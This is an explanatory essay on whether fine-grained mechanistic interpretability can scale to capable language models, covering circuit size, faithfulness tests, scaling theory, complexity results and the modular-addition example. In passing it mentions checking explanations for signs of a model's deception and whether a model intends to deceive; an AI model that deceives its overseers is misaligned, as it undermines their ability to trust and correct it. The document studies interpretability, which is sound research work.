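# Can fine-grained mechanistic explanation scale to complex behaviour in capable AI models, and can automation help?

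## What a fine-grained explanation of a model is, and why its size matters

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations of its internal parts. Today researchers mostly apply it to language models, the networks behind systems such as ChatGPT and Claude. Engineers design the training procedure of such a model, but nobody writes the steps the model follows. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model predicts text well, without any record of what the numbers mean. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace the effort to interpret those numbers back to work in the 1980s on how networks represent concepts. The modern form took shape around 2020, when researchers who studied image models began to look for small groups of parts that together run a recognisable algorithm.

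Some mechanistic interpretability research aims for partial findings with a practical use, such as a warning signal for one kind of bad output. Ambitious mechanistic interpretability aims to fully understand how a network works. Whether that is possible for a large model depends a good deal on how long the full explanation would be and who or what could read it.

### The parts of a language model

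Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability for every token that could come next. It writes a paragraph by repeating this one token at a time. Each token enters the model as a long list of numbers, and each layer in turn adds to those numbers. The running total is called the residual stream, and a single place in the list is called a channel.

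Two kinds of components read from the residual stream and add their results back to it. Attention heads move information between tokens. A head computes a "query" at one token, compares it with "keys" at earlier tokens, and copies a "value" from the tokens that match well. MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks work on each token separately. Each neuron in a block takes a weighted sum of channels, applies a simple nonlinear function to it, and adds the result to the stream. The multipliers in these sums are the model's weights, which stay fixed after training. The numbers the model computes on a particular text are its activations.

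Training works by lowering the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts. For a language model, the loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0 for a perfect prediction and ln 2, about 0.69, when the model splits its probability evenly between the correct token and one other.

An obvious plan would be to go through the neurons and write down what each one does. It fails because many neurons are polysemantic: they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual suspect is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by overlapping them (work from 2026 challenges it).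 On this view the natural unit is the feature, a direction in the space of activations that stands for one concept. An activation vector *x* is then roughly a sum

*x* ≈ *b* + Σ *f*ᵢ(*x*) *d*ᵢ

where *b* is a constant, *d*ᵢ is the direction of feature *i*, and *f*ᵢ(*x*) is how strongly that feature is active, which for most features on most inputs is zero. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that learns such a list of features from a model's activations. A transcoder does something similar for the computation of a whole layer. Bricken and colleagues rewrote the activations of 512 neurons in terms of as many as 131,072 features.

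Superposition may not be the only reason a neuron responds to several unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues give a small calculation with one on-off neuron and four equally common situations, A to D, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model can predict the token exactly a quarter of the time and must otherwise split its probability among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. So training favours the neuron that responds to two situations, even without superposition.

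### One behaviour at three levels of detail

A circuit is a set of a model's parts (nodes) and the connections between them (edges) that carries out a given behaviour. Granularity is the choice of how big a part counts as one node.

Suppose that a model has picked up a rule of British business letters. A letter that opens "Dear Sir" closes "Yours faithfully", while one that opens "Dear Ms Patel" closes "Yours sincerely". The behaviour to explain is the choice of token after "Yours". (The model and all its numbers are invented.)

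At the level of whole heads, the explanation fits in one sentence: an early head marks whether the greeting contains a name, and a late head carries the mark to the end of the letter. But each head contains four weight matrices (for queries, keys, values and output), and if the residual stream has 1,000 channels and each head is 50 channels wide, each matrix has 50,000 weights. The sentence doesn't explain any of these weights, and it can't be used to predict what the model would do with "Dear Dr" and no surname.

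A feature-level explanation might list a dozen edges and eight features, including "'Sir' or 'Madam' after 'Dear'", "surname after a title" and "the sign-off has begun". A reader can now see what information passes between the heads. But each feature is still a direction made of 1,000 numbers, and the explanation doesn't include the weights that compute it.

Suppose researchers explain the behaviour at the level of single weights, and 20,000 weights remain after they remove every one the behaviour doesn't need. A typical line of the explanation is "channel 412 feeds neuron 77 with weight −0.83", and no line mentions letters. No item has unexplained parts any more, but at fifty lines a page the explanation fills 400 pages.

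| Level | Items in the explanation | Numbers left unexplained inside each node or weight |
|---|---|---|
| Whole heads | 2 heads, 1 edge | 200,000 |
| Features | 8 features, 12 edges | 1,000 |
| Single weights | 20,000 weights | 0 |

An explanation's description length is the number of bits or words needed to write it down. The one-sentence version is short because it leaves most of the detail inside two parts that it doesn't explain.

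*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to want a fine-grained explanation despite its length. It argues that coarser methods get readable circuits by packing complicated, half-understood computation into their units, so the circuit may reflect the researcher's choice of units as well as the model's mechanism. OpenAI's own summary of that work, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), argues that the finest-grained explanations allow more confidence because they require the fewest assumptions, but that explaining complex behaviour this way takes much longer.

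Gao and colleagues count in the smallest units available. A node is one neuron, one attention channel, or one channel that a layer reads or writes, and an edge is one nonzero weight. A single neuron that reads one channel and writes to another therefore makes three nodes and two edges. Most circuit studies would treat the whole MLP block containing that neuron as a single node, so raw counts from different studies are not comparable. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) needs 189 whole attention heads to explain how a model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt, while *Sparse Transformer* (2026) presents a circuit of 11 neurons for predicting one word. A head contains many more weights than a neuron, so if both circuits were written out weight by weight, the ratio of their lengths would be far greater than 189 to 11.

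### Three claims about size

In an ordinary, dense model, almost all weights are nonzero. Gao and colleagues trained weight-sparse models, in which most weights are exactly zero, and found circuits for simple tasks that were small enough to read in full. In their limitations section, they described what they expected for larger models and more complex tasks.

They first claim that, even under optimistic assumptions, the method would give "extremely large and complicated circuits" for complex behaviour in more capable models, because its explanations are so fine-grained. They then suggest that making sense of such circuits may require automated interpretability, the use of AI systems to propose, test or assemble explanations of a model's parts. They also allow for the pessimistic possibility that capable models perform complex tasks in ways that no simple description captures, which would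 limit ambitious mechanistic interpretability as a whole.

The prediction of huge circuits is stated with almost no hedging, but it covers only one method at one level of detail, and a coarser description of the same behaviour would be shorter. The pessimistic case is raised only as a possibility, but if it holds, changing the units of description would not help.

Discussions of these claims often conflate whether a short, accurate explanation exists, whether anyone can find it, and whether anyone can use it. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 post on how to test explanations, separates these questions. The thinking inside a powerful AI system might be irreducibly complex, in which case no understandable explanation exists, or an explanation might exist but be impossible to find in practice.

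These two cases can look alike, since the researcher ends up with an enormous circuit in both. They are hard to tell apart partly because "smallest circuit" has several meanings. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) calls a circuit locally minimal if removing any single part breaks it, and cardinally minimal if no faithful circuit has fewer parts. Suppose one part adds 5 to a channel and another subtracts 5 from it. Removing either part ruins the output but removing both changes nothing, so a search that drops one part at a time will always keep the pair. A big circuit found by such a search is therefore weak evidence that no small one exists.

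*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, observes that a circuit can be faithful and still too large to understand. Such a circuit could still be useful if a machine can analyse it. Redwood Research were interested in procedures that would check an explanation's structure for signs of deception without any person or AI understanding its content. Readable output, meanwhile, is not always useful. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents tools that read a model's activations and asked them to predict how edits to a prompt would change the model's behaviour. The agents with the tools did no better than agents that had only the transcript. A complete circuit might do better than these current tools, but the result shows that a gain in prediction has to be measured.

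### How to test an explanation

We also need a way to tell a true explanation from one that is only plausible. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches what the model computes. The basic tool for testing faithfulness is ablation, in which researchers switch off a part of the model, or fix it at its average value, and see what changes.

Researchers test whether a circuit is sufficient for a behaviour by ablating everything outside it and checking whether the behaviour survives. They test whether it is necessary by ablating the circuit and leaving the rest. *Sparse Transformer* reports both results as ratios for an 11-neuron circuit that predicts the word "eat". The model gives the word 0.95 times its normal probability with the circuit alone and 0.2 times with the circuit removed, so something outside the circuit also contributes. The paper calls the second ratio completeness.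 *From Approximation to Emergence* uses "completeness test" for the opposite experiment, in which the tester replaces everything outside the explanation, so a reader who compares scores should check which parts the researchers ablated.

The value that replaces an ablated part also matters. Gao and colleagues freeze each deleted node at its average over the training text, then look for the smallest circuit that achieves a loss of 0.15 on a task, equivalent to giving the right token a probability of about 86%. Redwood Research object that the part may never take its average value, so the test can push the model into a state it never enters in normal use. Gao and colleagues reply that this should harm performance much more often than help it, so the method is unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is.

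They also had a reason to avoid a popular alternative, activation patching, in which the tester copies an activation from a run on one prompt into a run on a slightly different prompt. Patching picks out only what differs between the two prompts. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of patching from "the capital of Italy is" into "the capital of France is". The experiment can locate what turns "Paris" into "Rome", but not what makes the answer a city.

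Ablation shows which parts of a model matter, but it doesn't test a researcher's description of what a part does. To test that, the researcher can use the description to predict the part's activations, then replace the real values with the predictions. Gao and colleagues suspected that one query channel in a circuit was effectively constant, so they set it to a constant across the whole training distribution. The loss rose by 0.000026 per token, less than a fifth of the rise from zeroing it. Sharkey and colleagues describe a more demanding test from work on image models, in which researchers used their account of how the network detects curves to build replacement parts by hand, then put them into the network.

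Causal scrubbing, the method in the Redwood Research post, extends substitution to a whole explanation at once. In the business-letter example, the claim was that the early head's output carries only whether the greeting contains a name. If that is right, the head's outputs on a letter to Ms Patel and a letter to Mr Jones are interchangeable, and swapping them should not change the model's choice after "Yours". Parts that are irrelevant under the explanation can take their values from any letter. The procedure works back from the model's output towards the input, making random swaps of every kind the explanation allows, and then measures how much of the model's performance remains.

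Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that classifies strings of brackets as balanced or unbalanced. They made one claim about which heads matter and two more about how those heads compute their results. The claim about which heads matter, combined with one of the other two, recovered 88% or 84% of the model's performance, depending on which was added. All three together recovered 72%. More specific claims permit more swaps, so a finer explanation is harder to confirm, and a coarse one scores well partly because it specifies less. On another small model, they tested the standard account of induction, in which the model finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever followed it. The simple version of this account recovered 35% of performance, and several amendments raised that to 86%.

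The method can still pass a false explanation. It cannot distinguish two features that always occur together in the test data. It can also miss parts that suppress a behaviour, because leaving them out only improves the score on inputs where the behaviour is right. Something similar may explain why the 189 heads in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* do better on their own than the intact model does, which counts as a mismatch in a test of faithfulness.

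Few researchers have adopted causal scrubbing. Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote the post, said in a later comment under it that this was partly because of the effort involved and partly because the method makes explanations look bad, in his view because they are bad. He doubted that anyone had produced a very faithful explanation of a model beyond toy size. Gao and colleagues concede that their circuits do not fully meet the standard, because they can swap values that their account treats as equivalent, but only on some tasks, and because freezing irrelevant parts at an average is a less demanding test than replacing them at random.

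### One task or all inputs

Every test so far uses some set of inputs, and a circuit that passes has passed only on those inputs. Gao and colleagues describe a circuit for closing a quotation in Python code. Its four components have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. The other 32 may do nothing of interest or may serve different purposes on other text, and the circuit doesn't show which. A global explanation would cover all 41 edges on any input.

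That is a much stronger claim, and descriptions of parts often fail when they are tested on a wider range of data. Sharkey and colleagues cite a study of BERT, an older language model, in which people interpreted the same direction in activation space very differently depending on which dataset their examples came from. Bricken and colleagues therefore ask that the description of a feature make sense on diverse data, including examples made up to test it. An attribution graph is much narrower in scope. It is a diagram of which features influenced which others when a model produced a single response to a single prompt, and it explains only that response.

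Even a single task can have more than one candidate circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) extracted 75 circuits across five models for copying a token from earlier in the text, varying only how common the tokens were. The circuits had different connections but worked on one another's inputs, which suggests that the search had picked different subsets of the same redundant machinery. Testing a circuit with every outgoing connection of its selected parts, instead of only the selected connections, raised its apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

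Circuits typically explain behaviours like copying a token. Gao and colleagues' tasks all involve choosing between two possible next tokens, and the largest model Makou and colleagues studied has 1.4 billion parameters. By contrast, the agents that Karvonen and colleagues ran in 2026 read transcripts, could call tools, and forecast the results of experiments. A single answer from such an agent depends on a long chain of next-token choices, each conditioned on the text and tool output before it.

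## Theoretical arguments about how short an explanation can be

Nobody has written out a complete explanation of a large language model, so any figure for its length is a guess. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, informally estimated that an explanation of all of a model's parts would be at most about 1,000 times shorter, in bits, than the model itself. For a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, nearly all of them weights), the explanation would then take at least 100 million words, or 200,000 pages. That is 500 times the length of the invented weight-by-weight account of the business-letter rule, which ran to 400 pages.

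Greenblatt expects explanations to be shorter than the model because they can rely on concepts humans already have. A model that can name every national capital has to store them all in its weights, but an explanation can say that the model can name them and list only the ones it gets wrong, because the reader can look up the rest. Greenblatt thinks there is a limit to how much this can shorten an explanation, which is why he doesn't go beyond a factor of 1,000.

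### The arithmetic behind 100 million words

Greenblatt counts 10 bits per word, so 100 million words hold a billion bits. If that is a thousandth of what the model holds, the model holds a trillion bits, or one bit per parameter if it has a trillion parameters. The result depends on the assumption of one bit per parameter, which he doesn't state. Developers commonly store each parameter in 16 bits. Many of those bits hardly matter, since models often still work well with each parameter rounded to 4 bits, but it is unclear how far below 16 the count should go. The factor of 1,000 is also a guess. The table varies both the bits per parameter and this factor, for a single reader who reads 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year.

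| Bits per parameter | Explanation shorter than model by | Words | Pages | Years to read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 times | 100 million | 200,000 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 1,000 times | 400 million | 800,000 | 13 |
| 16 | 1,000 times | 1.6 billion | 3.2 million | 53 |
| 1 | 100 times | 1 billion | 2 million | 33 |
| 16 | 100 times | 16 billion | 32 million | 533 |

One determined person could finish reading the explanation in the first row. A team could finish it in months, but no member would have read all of it. No individual could finish reading the explanation in the last row.

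The estimate assumes that an explanation exists, and none of these figures is evidence against that. The explanation's length is a problem only if one person has to hold it all in mind. Greenblatt imagines an overall understanding that might be represented only implicitly, which people could query with specific questions. An AI system could in principle read the explanation for us. Some critics object that this only moves the problem, because somebody must then explain that AI. The objection is weaker where people can run a substitution test on the explanation, since the test doesn't depend on trusting whoever wrote it.

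The estimate also covers every part of a model, so it doesn't give a figure for a single behaviour, which might use a small fraction of the parts. Nobody has measured the compression factor for a large model, but researchers working on compact proofs can measure something similar in very small ones. They judge an explanation by how much it shortens a proof of the model's performance.

### Why 90% of the optimization is a strict standard

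The length of an explanation depends on how much it has to explain. Greenblatt asks for a "very good" understanding of almost any randomly chosen part of the model, meaning one that accounts for 90% of the bits of optimization that training applied to that part. Training selects among possible settings, and each halving of their range counts as one bit of optimization. He says someone who understood a whole model this well could build an AI that works as well as the original would have with 90% of its training compute.

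Most published tests measure how much of the loss an explanation recovers, and recovering 90% is far easier than meeting Greenblatt's standard, which is to match a model trained with 90% of the compute. Suppose a model has a loss of 2 and blind guessing has a loss of 10. An explanation that recovers 90% of the difference has a loss of 2.8. If loss falls with training compute *C* as *C*^(−0.05), an illustrative exponent, the model would have reached a loss of 2.8 with about 1/840 of its compute. It would have reached 2.01 with 90% of its compute, so an explanation has to recover about 99.87% of the difference to meet Greenblatt's standard.

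He thought the field was doing badly by this measure. He wrote that explanations typically performed worse than a much smaller model would, even though researchers had picked the parts that were easiest to explain. Picking parts at random is meant to prevent this. He estimated that the hand-built curve detectors for image models accounted for about 50% of the loss and probably well under 10% of the bits.

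Greenblatt's standard is demanding, and many uses of interpretability would need less. But it fits the goal of understanding a network fully, and it shows why researchers can recover a high percentage of a model's loss and still not know most of what the model has learned.

### A long tail of skills

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) offers a theory of what those last few per cent might consist of. It tries to explain why the loss of language models falls smoothly as they grow, while particular abilities seem to appear suddenly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues conjecture that what a model learns comes in indivisible pieces, called quanta. A quantum might be a fact, an algorithm or some other basic skill, and a model has either learned it or not. Some quanta help with prediction more often than others, so models learn the most often useful ones first,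 and bigger models learn more quanta in the same order.

The last conjecture is that the frequencies follow a power law. The *k*th quantum helps on a randomly chosen token with probability

*p*ₖ ∝ *k*^(−(α+1))

where α is a positive constant. If every quantum lowers the loss by the same amount wherever it is used, the loss that remains after the first *n* is proportional to the combined frequency of all the others:

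*L*ₙ − *L*_∞ ∝ Σ *p*ₖ (over all *k* > *n*) ∝ *n*^(−α), approximately

Here *L*_∞ is the loss of an ideal model that has learned everything. Halving the remaining loss requires multiplying *n* by 2^(1/α). For an illustrative α of 0.3, that factor is about ten, so halving the remaining loss once takes about ten times as many quanta, and halving it twice takes about a hundred times as many.

An explanation that lists a model's skills from the most common to the rarest faces the same long tail of rare skills. If a model has learned a million quanta, again with α at 0.3, the 1,000 most common account for about 90% of the improvement that the million bring. An explanation can therefore leave out 99.9% of the quanta and still score about 90% on recovered loss. Reaching 99% takes about 160,000 quanta, and reaching the 99.87% from the compute example takes about 740,000.

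This picture is fairly hopeful, even though the full explanation would be long. Michaud and colleagues point out that if the hypothesis is correct, understanding a network reduces to listing its quanta, which researchers could perhaps translate into something like code. Each entry might be short enough for one person to understand, even if nobody could read the whole list. But the hypothesis does not limit how long a single entry can be.

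### Tests of the skill theory

Michaud and colleagues first built a dataset in which the hypothesis was true by design. Each input had 100 bits and a label identifying one of 500 subtasks, whose frequencies followed a power law. In each subtask, the network had to tell whether three particular bits contained an odd or even number of ones. Small networks learned each subtask abruptly, at different points in training, but their average loss fell smoothly. Discrete skills can therefore produce a smooth loss curve, but the experiment doesn't show whether natural text is structured like this dataset.

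To test the theory on natural text, the paper measured the loss of seven models from Pythia, a family of open language models, on about 10 million tokens. Loss fell with model size as a power law with an exponent of 0.083 for the six smallest models, but the largest broke the trend. On some tokens the loss dropped at one model size, as the theory predicts for a token that depends on a single quantum. On most tokens it improved at several sizes, which could mean that most tokens depend on many quanta, or that there are no discrete quanta at all. According to the paper, its riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete.

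They also tried to find quanta directly by taking 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and grouping those whose loss depended on the weights in a similar way. Many of the groups made sense, including one for continuing a numbered sequence. If the exponent of 0.083 reflects the frequencies of quanta, group size should fall with rank as a power law with a slope of about −1.08. The measured slope was −1.24, with an uncertainty they estimated at 0.2 or more.

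They count this as rough agreement, but the gap matters a great deal for the length of an explanation. A slope of −1.24 implies an α of 0.24, so that halving the remaining loss takes 18 times as many quanta. With an α of 0.083 it takes about 4,200 times as many. (Both figures measure the gap to an ideal model. A real model has learned only a finite number of quanta, and an explanation that lists them all has nothing left to explain.)

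Later papers have found the theory useful but haven't settled whether it is true. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) applies it to programs that learn board games, and finds that the frequencies of board positions in Connect Four and Pentago also follow a power law. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses it to derive a formula for how model size and the amount of distinct training text jointly limit performance. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory accurately predicts the effect of model size but usually underestimates how fast the loss falls with more training steps. The paper's own "Domino" model, in which one skill starts to form once another is complete, seems to fit published results better on this point, though the paper doesn't claim that the model fully describes scaling.

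Another weakness of the theory is that it treats skills as independent. According to *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026), the quanta that researchers extract from a trained model often don't correspond to interpretable skills, and the theory leaves out how skills build on one another. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites evidence on both points. One group split a language model's loss by type of example and found sudden improvements that the average had hidden, which favours discrete skills. Another examined models saved at different stages of training and found that they mastered component tasks before the tasks that combine them. Such dependencies would shorten an explanation, because the entry for a compound skill could refer to the entries for its components, but a reader would have to understand those entries first.

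A power law in the loss is also weak evidence for quanta, because other theories predict one. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) predicts how fast loss falls with more training data, using a formula that contains no skills. The formula relies on two measurable properties of text: how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens with distance, and how quickly the next token becomes easier to predict as the context gets longer. An MIT study covered in The Decoder's *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably* traces the power law to superposition, and the article notes that models with more overlap between concepts are harder to interpret. Ari Brill's *Neural scaling laws rooted in the data distribution* tries to unite the discrete and smooth accounts. In his model, a natural dataset consists either of many separate clusters,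 whose sizes follow a power law, or mostly of one smooth surface. If language is mainly like the smooth surface, a network may approximate it a little better everywhere as it grows, and there would be no list of skills for an explanation to work through.

### The difficulty of finding a small circuit

Even if some behaviour has a short explanation in the form of a small circuit, testing every possible circuit to find it is impractical. A network of only 100 neurons has about 10³⁰ subsets of neurons, and a computer that tested a billion of them per second would need 40 trillion years. Finding the circuit therefore depends on whether a more efficient method exists.

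Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, proved that the basic version of this problem is NP-hard. No method can solve every case in time polynomial in the size of the neural network unless P = NP, which most computer scientists consider very unlikely. Their proof starts from a problem that is known to be hard in general, which is to tell whether a social network contains *k* people who all know one another. They convert any social network into a small neural network that contains a sufficient circuit of *k*(*k*−1)/2 + *k* + 2 neurons (eight for three friends) exactly when such a group exists. A fast method for finding small circuits would therefore also be a fast method for finding groups of friends.

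Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, extended the analysis to most of the questions that circuit researchers ask. They studied standalone MLPs and measured circuit size in individual neurons. They analysed a local version of each question, about known inputs, and a global version, about every possible input. In the table, "hard" covers NP-hard and closely related problems, and "fast" means solvable in polynomial time.

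| What the researcher wants | Known inputs | All possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| A circuit below a given size that reproduces the output by itself | Hard | Harder still |
| A small set of neurons whose removal changes the output | Hard | Hard |
| A small set of neurons that changes the output when fixed at a chosen value | Hard | Hard |
| A small set of activations that, copied from one input, imposes its output on others | Hard | Hard |
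| A small set of neurons that overlaps with every sufficient circuit | Hard | Hard |
| A check that the output survives the removal of any few neurons from a given set | Hard, but feasible if the set is small | Hard, but feasible if the set and the number of input neurons are small |
| Neurons that respond to one group of inputs and not to another | Fast | Unknown |
| A sufficient circuit with at least one neuron known to be indispensable | Fast | Unknown |

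The problems stay hard even when the network is shallow or the circuit sought has few neurons. Accepting an approximate answer often doesn't help either. For the first five problems in the table, the paper rules out methods that always come within a fixed number of neurons of the best answer, methods that can get within any chosen percentage of it given enough computing time, and three kinds of method that may occasionally fail or run slowly. The result about percentages doesn't by itself exclude a method that always finds a circuit at most, say, twice as large as the smallest.

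The last row of the table describes a quasi-minimal circuit, which can be found quickly by starting with the whole network, deleting neurons one at a time until the output changes, and then putting the last one back. The resulting circuit works and needs that last neuron, but any number of the others may be unnecessary. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that popular automated methods, which delete components one by one, are well suited to this easier problem and unlikely to solve the hard ones. That would explain why such methods often return circuits that contain unnecessary parts or fail on new inputs.

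These results concern how hard circuits are to find, so they don't rule out that every behaviour has a tiny circuit that nobody can locate. They also concern only the worst case. The proofs use networks that the authors wired by hand to encode a hard puzzle, and training may never produce anything similar. Engineers routinely solve large cases of other NP-hard problems, because practical cases have a structure that software can exploit. The authors suggest that researchers could use such software for the local versions of the problem, which are no harder than the puzzles it was built for.

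The 2024 paper still claims that its analysis gives a lower bound on the difficulty of real interpretability problems. This is true for a method that must work on every network, but applying it to trained networks requires a further argument. The 2025 paper concedes that trained networks might have a structure that makes small circuits easier to find, but argues that the evidence so far is against this, since current methods often produce circuits that are unfaithful, too large or inconsistent with each other.

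Poor results from current methods don't prove that better ones are impossible, but optimists would still need to show that better ones are possible. That would require a property that researchers can measure in trained networks, evidence that the property persists as networks get larger, and a search method that provably works whenever the property holds. Without such a proof, researchers could plant circuits of known size in otherwise normally trained networks and check whether a search finds them. Success would be weaker evidence, since planted circuits might be unusually easy to find.

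### Complex systems and edge cases

*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), an essay by Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott in AI Frontiers, makes a broader and less formal argument. It groups AI models with the weather, living organisms and the mind as complex systems, in which huge numbers of components interact through weak, nonlinear connections. Meteorologists don't trace every molecule in the atmosphere, and few psychologists try to explain a decision neuron by neuron. The essay recommends that AI researchers likewise work from the top down, starting with patterns of activity across many neurons.

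They doubt that an advanced model can be compressed into an explanation that a person can work with. The model's weights take up terabytes, while the explanation should ideally fit in short-term memory, which they put at less than a kilobyte, or around a paragraph. If such compression were possible, they say, the model could probably have been far simpler to begin with. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could decide whether an image contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved ages ago.

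A paragraph, at about a kilobyte, is far shorter than any explanation Greenblatt had in mind. His 100 million words come to 125 megabytes, some 125,000 times as much. It is hard to disagree that no paragraph could capture a whole language model, but a library might, or a paragraph might capture one behaviour. The argument that a short explanation implies a simpler model is also weak, because training may need a large network to find a solution that a smaller one could carry out. The essay itself notes that models often keep much of their behaviour after researchers remove entire layers, which suggests a good deal of redundancy that an explanation would not have to repeat.

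The weather analogy also suggests that short explanations are possible. Meteorology succeeds because air pressure and temperature summarise what the molecules do, briefly and accurately enough for most purposes. So complexity at the lowest level doesn't rule out a short explanation in larger units. It does count against explanations in terms of single neurons and weights, and Gao and colleagues' prediction of enormous circuits was about explanations of that kind.

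Hendrycks and Hiscott have a better argument about rare cases. They say that much of a model's complexity exists to handle situations where no simple rule gives the right answer, and that a compressed explanation will drop these first. Many of the risks also arise in these situations. The skill theory leads to a similar conclusion, because in the example with a million quanta, an explanation with 1,000 entries could recover 90% of the loss and miss every rare skill. A reader interested in danger could look for the relevant skills instead of going through the list by frequency, but this would work only as well as their method for recognising a dangerous skill before it has been explained.

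The essay adds that more than a decade of effort has brought almost no returns. Interpretability researchers dispute that; in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), Christopher Potts wrote that the number of success stories was "rising fast". A poor record would be evidence that explanations are hard to find, and would leave open whether they exist. (Whether anyone needs a full explanation for safety is a separate dispute.)

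### Systems with no shortcut

A related argument relies on computational irreducibility, Stephen Wolfram's term for a process whose result nobody can work out faster than by running it step by step. Proponents argue that a capable AI system interacting with the world is probably such a process, as ecosystems and brains seem to be. If so, studying a model's internals is no faster a way to learn what it will do than trying it out in the setting where it will operate. Proponents cite the Human Brain Project, a European programme that set out to simulate the brain and fell far short.

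Irreducibility concerns how long it takes to compute an outcome, and it puts no lower limit on the length of an explanation. Wolfram's standard examples, elementary cellular automata, show the difference. Each cell in a row is black or white, and its next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. That gives eight cases, so eight bits specify the rule completely. Yet some of these rules produce patterns that nobody knows how to predict without running them, so the short explanation doesn't help much with prediction.

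It does threaten one reason for wanting an explanation, which is to predict what a model will do in untested situations. The usual reply is that useful predictions can be coarse. Nobody can predict a strong chess program's exact moves without running it, but someone who recognised a search for winning positions inside it could predict that it will probably win. People also predict each other fairly well from goals and habits, without examining neurons. Whether a model intends to deceive might be a similarly coarse fact, but sceptics suspect that it depends on the fine details of many interacting parts, much as a behavioural trait depends on many genes.

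The comparison with the brain is also weaker than it looks. Researchers can read every weight and activation of a network, rerun it exactly, and follow it throughout training, none of which is possible with a brain. This access would not make an irreducible process predictable, but it could make a short description much easier to find, if one exists. The Human Brain Project may also have failed for ordinary reasons, such as bad management and overly ambitious goals.

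## Very small models that researchers tried to explain completely

Some networks are so small that a computer can run them on every possible input. Researchers can then check an explanation against everything the network does, rather than against one task or a sample of text. This makes very small networks good for testing whether a trained network has a complete explanation at all. The best-known attempt studied a network that does modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock.

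### Addition on a circle

In modular addition, numbers start again from zero when they reach a fixed limit, as hours do on a clock. With a limit of 113, 55 + 71 = 13, because 126 is 13 more than 113 (*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, 2025). Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons and about 226,000 weights on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023). The network soon memorised those sums but failed on the rest. After around 10,000 passes over the training data, it began to get nearly all of the rest right too. Researchers use the term "grokking" for this delayed jump in accuracy.

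By studying the weights, Nanda and colleagues found that the network turns numbers into angles and adds the angles. To add *a* and *b* with a limit of *P*, it works as follows:

1. It chooses a whole number *k*, sets *w* = 2π*k*/*P*, and represents each input by the cosine and sine of its angle, *wa* or *wb*.
2. It combines them into the cosine and sine of the summed angle, using cos *w*(*a*+*b*) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb* and sin *w*(*a*+*b*) = sin *wa* cos *wb* + cos *wa* sin *wb*.
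3. It gives each possible answer *c* the score cos *w*(*a*+*b*−*c*), which is 1 for the right answer and lower for the others.
4. It does this for several values of *k*, adds up the scores, and picks the answer with the highest total.

*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) uses the sum 8 + 6 = 2 on a 12-hour clock. With *k* = 1, each hour is 30°, so 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. Step 2 gives a cosine of (−0.5)(−1) − (−0.87)(0) = 0.5 and a sine of (−0.87)(−1) + (−0.5)(0) = 0.87, so the angle is 60°, or two o'clock. The answer 2 scores 1, only slightly more than its neighbours 1 and 3, which score 0.87. With *k* = 5, each hour is 150°, and the neighbours score −0.87. When the scores for both values of *k* are added, the answer 2 has a total of 2 and no other hour has more than 1. The trained network used five values of *k*: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

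Tests that altered the network's computation support this account. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single *k* closely matched the activations. When Nanda and colleagues replaced those neurons with their formulas, the loss rose by 3% and accuracy stayed the same. Blocking the ten signals that carry the sines and cosines of the five frequencies from the neurons to the output raised the loss to 5.27, worse than guessing at random among the 113 answers (4.73). Deleting every frequency except those five from the output lowered the already tiny loss by 70%, which also means the network contains something the account leaves out.

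The account also helped explain grokking. Nanda and colleagues tracked the five frequencies through training and found that the circuit had formed gradually, well before the jump in test accuracy, which came while training was removing the memorised answers. Barez and colleagues report that a later theory, in which a memorising circuit competes with a general one, predicted two new variants of grokking that experiments then confirmed.

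*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) said the network performs a "completely understandable algorithm". But in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) point out that nobody had explained how the MLP block computes its output. Earlier work described the block's inputs and outputs, and could confirm that description only by running the block on every input.

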